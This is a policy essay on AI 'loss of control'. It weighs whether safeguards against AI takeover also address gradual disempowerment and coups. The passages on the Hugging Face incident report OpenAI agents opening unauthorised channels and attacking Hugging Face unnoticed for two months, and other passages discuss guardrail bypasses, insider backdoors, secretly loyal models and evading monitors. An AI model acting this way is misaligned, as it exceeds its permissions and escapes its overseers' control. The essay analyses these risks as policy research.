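Funding for work on the rest of the broad meaning would be good evidence that defenders take it seriously. A contract for work on "loss of control" could pay for an auditor to plant mistakes, or for a yearly exercise in which officials work without AI. The results would also need to have consequences, such as a limit on further automation, because a measurement that nobody acts on would be little better evidence than a broad definition. It would also help if a second edition of the review by Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on passive loss, even if every grade were "speculative".

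A few early signs suggest that research is keeping the broad meaning. The Eurasia Review piece cites a May 2026 report on loss of oversight, for which the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts. The report concluded that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless somebody intervenes. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed ways of estimating how much influence people have lost. But Apollo made its exclusions after the *International AI Safety Report* had pointed out, in January 2025, how little passive loss had been studied, and so did Uuk and colleagues. Two years is a short time for a young field to develop a difficult measure, but the Commission designed and awarded a programme of tests for AI models in the same period.

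The Commission's next round of contracts may provide the clearest evidence. If it funds studies of how well public bodies can manage without AI and lists them under "loss of control", the defenders' answer will look sincere. If it lists them under "sociotechnical risks", the work will still be done, but it will be harder to argue that "loss of control" is the name for it.

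## Whether guarding against takeover also guards against gradual loss

If the same safeguards work against a runaway agent and a ministry's excessive automation, it matters little whether the European Commission calls both "loss of control". An official who prepared only for the agent would also protect the ministry without intending to. But if the safeguards conflict, she could make one danger worse while trying to reduce the other, and a single name might keep her from noticing.

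### More control or wider distribution

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, thinks some safeguards do conflict. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines that the arrival of artificial general intelligence has gone very badly and asks what could have caused it. The possible causes he lists include catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a few people taking power, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states.

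Misuse and misalignment seem to call for more control. Governments could keep the strongest models and the research behind them in trusted hands, and restrict open models, which anyone can download and alter. The danger that a few people take power seems to call for the opposite, which is to spread AI widely and make governments and AI companies more open about how they use it. So a remedy for one danger can make another more likely.

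Barak recommends a middle course. For cyberattacks, he thinks helping defenders matters at least as much as blocking attackers, because AI could install patches and watch for intruders at a hospital that can't afford security staff. For biological weapons, he would have models refuse dangerous questions, but mainly to allow time for other defences, such as screening DNA orders. He is particularly worried about concentrated power, so he wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. His employer sells access to its models and would gain from that advice, though he writes that his opinions are his own.

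Barak guesses that if things go badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several failures. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies save it for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and takes all new models off general release. Only AI companies and national security agencies now have the best systems. Rumours about these systems spread, China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

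The story is unlikely to happen exactly as written, but the restriction in it is a reasonable response to misuse. The damage comes from how rivals react to the restriction, which no test of a model would reveal.

### Seven measures compared

The table rates the probable effect of seven common measures on sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment and the concentration of power among a few people. The ratings are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

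| Measure | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Helps, but may come too late | Little effect | Helps if testers look for hidden loyalties |
| Incident reporting | Helps if somebody notices the incident | Little effect unless slow failures count as incidents | Helps if the reports are public |
| Limits on what AI systems may access | Helps | Helps a little | Doesn't restrain whoever sets the limits |
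| Restricted access to frontier models | Helps for a time | Unclear | Harms, unless there are outside checks |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Helps early on | Little effect once people depend on the system | Depends on who holds the switch |
| Limits on delegating public decisions | Helps a little | Helps | Helps |
| Wide distribution of AI | Probably harms | Unclear | Helps |

Testing before release can catch a model that deceives its testers. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a test at the point of release would have come too late. Incident reporting can also come too late, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites OpenAI's account, in which the agents first opened unauthorised channels in May. The company noticed only in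 mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. The ministry never has an incident to report, though a regulator could require it to report a failed exercise in working without AI.

Limits on access would hinder the runaway agent more than the ministry's systems, which need their permissions. They also wouldn't restrain a president who can grant his own systems any permission. An off switch wouldn't help the ministry, because its officials are afraid to use it. During a coup, the government could use the switch to stop the plotters' AI, but if the plotters controlled it, they could stop everyone else's.

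Limits on delegating public decisions come closest to helping in every case. If officials must decide some benefit claims themselves, a few of them will still know the rules when a new government wants to change them. Human officials can also refuse an order. Barak has warned of a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI tax officials that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government sent them after its opponents. Keep The Future Human, which argues for building AI only as a controllable tool, combines this measure with limits on access. It calls for people to make the important decisions and for guarantees that restrict whatever AI does on its own.

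There is little evidence, however, that human involvement works. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises the idea in the EU's AI Act that human oversight makes it possible to regulate what AI systems decide, as lacking both evidence and a clear account of what oversight requires. Oversight offers no protection if the official approves whatever the system produces.

Distributing AI models widely probably makes takeover and misuse harder to prevent, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The effect on gradual disempowerment is unclear, because wide distribution would give ordinary people and small organisations better tools for defending their interests but also help employers automate faster.

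### Correctable by whom

Defenders of a single name could reply that most of these measures serve one purpose, keeping people able to correct AI systems, which is worth doing whichever danger is greatest. This argument is a reconstruction, but Barak comes close to it. Among the steps he thinks would be "good in most cases", he puts technical safety first. It reduces the danger from misaligned AI, and it gives oversight bodies AI systems they can rely on to check a government that also uses AI. Safer systems would also cause fewer of the accidents that contribute to a hot mess. If officials in the ministry had been able to reliably change all forty systems, they could have carried out the new government's policy.

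But a system that people can easily correct will obey whoever holds the controls, so the defenders still need to answer Chin and colleagues' question about who is in control.

One possible answer is to build AI that refuses to help with a power grab. Barak praises the section on this in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but he thinks that relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail". A model in a classified facility gets very little information beyond its task, whereas a human worker can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news, so the model may not recognise that the task is part of a coup. He also doesn't want AI to decide when to leak state secrets, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for civil liberties. He would rather give oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens powerful AI of their own. The oversight bodies' systems could include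 monitors that read secret files and then have their memories erased.

These safeguards conflict because a system that refuses its owner's orders for good reasons is also harder to correct if its reasons turn out to be bad. Barak's monitors avoid the problem only if governments let them in, and a government that planned to abuse its power would have strong reasons to keep them out.

The conflict is much milder if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Governments would then have little need for the measures that concentrate power most.

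### When people use AI to seize power

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that no longer needed human soldiers and police would have less reason to spare the communities it recruits them from. AI could also let a small group carry out a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system without proper supervision. Some of them begin to use it to gather power for themselves. A test before release would miss this, since the company hasn't released the system.

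*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how plotters could seize power through an automated military. They could use political means, cyberattacks, or backdoors and instructions planted by insiders to take over the AI systems that control it. The paper also considers slower routes, in which a leading company or country turns a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by filing patents on a huge scale or shaping regulation to suit itself.

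These scenarios don't show that concentrated power must end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims this has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. It adds that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe.

Some safeguards should work against both coup plotters and misaligned AI. For instance, a log of everything a company's internal models do would help investigators in either case. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* thought the two sets of safeguards would be similar in "a just world". In a cynical world, the commenter wrote, leaders would guard against a coup by installing their own allies to supervise the AI companies. The commenter didn't endorse the cynical version, but people who fear that their rivals will seize power do have a reason to want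 more power themselves.

Another comment, on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that coups could lead to AI takeover. Most people would oppose the plotters, who therefore couldn't easily use people to monitor their AI. They would have to trust the AI, which could keep the power for itself if it were misaligned.

If so, a safeguard against takeover could backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting access to the strongest models cuts the chance that AI takes over on its own from 1% to 0.7%. The restriction also gives a few people a large advantage, which raises the chance of an attempted coup from 1% to 2%. If AI keeps the power in a share x of those attempts, and the two routes never overlap, the total chance of AI takeover is:

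Without the restriction: 1% + (1% × x)

With the restriction: 0.7% + (2% × x)

The totals are equal when x is 0.3. Nobody knows whether AI would keep the power in more than 30% of attempts, but if it would, the restriction makes AI takeover more likely.

### Restricting the strongest models

The American government tried a restriction of this kind in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and offered it to selected partners through Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* pointed out that many of them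 work on the models at Anthropic.

The immediate worry seems to have been misuse. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that the head of Amazon had told the White House that researchers had bypassed the guardrails of Fable 5, another new Anthropic model. The department lifted the controls at the end of June but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its newest model to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. In July, CNBC reported that the government was deciding which organisations could have the strongest models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

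A restriction like this offers some protection against takeover and misuse, because fewer people might turn a model to crime and a misaligned model can reach fewer computers. Officials worry most about open models because anyone with a copy can train the guardrails out of it, as Leicht explains in *Locked Down*. However, the protection lasts only while companies comply, nobody leaks the technology and no rival matches it, and Business Standard considers these assumptions fairly stringent. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the cut-off could discourage foreign governments and companies from building their future on American AI. If they turned to other suppliers, the restriction would cover less of the world.

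Restricting customers also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI. Barak thinks closed settings can be riskier in one respect, because a failure that millions of outside users would have spotted may go unnoticed.

The restriction would change almost nothing for the welfare ministry, since sorting benefit claims doesn't require one of the strongest systems in the world. It might slow automation elsewhere, but it could also leave courts and newspapers with weaker tools than the government they are supposed to check.

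The most worrying effect is on human power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two hypothetical abuses. Officials could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse to do the same for the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

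These worries are hard to dismiss because the administration has kept its framework for frontier models secret. It finalised the framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The large AI companies had read it, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In June, John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE had complained in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) that nobody knew which factors officials were using. Publishing the criteria would also have a drawback. One startup founder told Axios, in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that AI companies could try to "game" any benchmarks in the rules.

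Leicht expects governments to lock down frontier AI whatever their critics say. He warns that a lockdown could last, because a government could use the best AI to monitor chips and stop others from catching up. He would therefore divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. The Center for American Progress similarly accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These checks needn't cause a dangerous delay, since a court can review an emergency order after it takes effect.

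The name matters here because the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of "loss of control" excludes a seizure of power with obedient AI. An official in charge of preventing "loss of control" could count a secret partner list as a success even if it made such a seizure more likely, because nobody had asked her to consider that danger.

### Competition and the pace of adoption

Even well-chosen safeguards fail if people are too rushed to use them. Torreggiani and colleagues argue that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can learn to control it, and that the fear of falling behind doesn't justify this unless safeguards keep pace. They compare AI companies to steam-age industrialists, who claimed that rapid innovation made rules obsolete while boilers kept exploding into the early 1900s. They also compare AI companies to social media companies, which raced for users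 although internal documents indicate that they knew of the harm to young people. In both cases, those who moved first benefited, and people with little say in the decision were harmed.

This is a good argument that the safeguards overlap, because the same pressure could make a laboratory overlook its agents for two months and a ministry drop its checks. Requiring a task's safeguards to be working before anyone hands it to AI would help with both. But most of the failures that Torreggiani and colleagues list are agents breaking into computer systems, so their evidence is stronger for runaway agents than for ministries dropping their checks. Their project, which tests AI in education before it spreads, is closer to the ministry's case.

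Slowing everyone down could still concentrate power. Barak warns that a pause in developing AI might entrench the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. If companies could keep selling their existing models, they might also compete harder for customers before the pause ended. But a slowdown doesn't have to concentrate power. Barak was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's plan for one includes full openness about research and wide distribution of AI.

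### Findings that would show overlap or conflict

Experiments could settle some of the disputed entries in the table. Researchers could train some models to secretly serve one person and others to pursue an unwanted goal, then check whether the same audit catches both. If it does, testing for misalignment also guards against coups. If the secretly loyal models pass because they behave perfectly until the person they serve gives an order, researchers need separate tests for coups.

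Limits on delegation would be fairly easy to study. The test with planted mistakes could compare two benefit offices, one where an official has to sign every decision and one where no signature is required. The auditor could then ask both to apply a new policy. If the officials who sign catch no more mistakes and adopt the new policy no faster, the signature requirement isn't working as a safeguard.

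To assess restricted access, investigators would need the list of partners and the criteria for choosing them. If equally secure organisations are granted or refused access depending on their politics, the restriction is concentrating power. Investigators could also count where dangerous incidents begin. If most begin inside AI companies and their trusted partners, keeping everyone else out does little to prevent takeover. Early counts may be misleading, however. Leicht notes that the worst incidents so far have come from safety-conscious organisations partly because hardly anyone else has models as strong as theirs.

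The White House accord could soon produce some of this evidence. Its six signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls concern models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. At little extra cost, an auditor could also record which executives have unrestricted access to unreleased models and what they use them for. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, none of which includes such a record.
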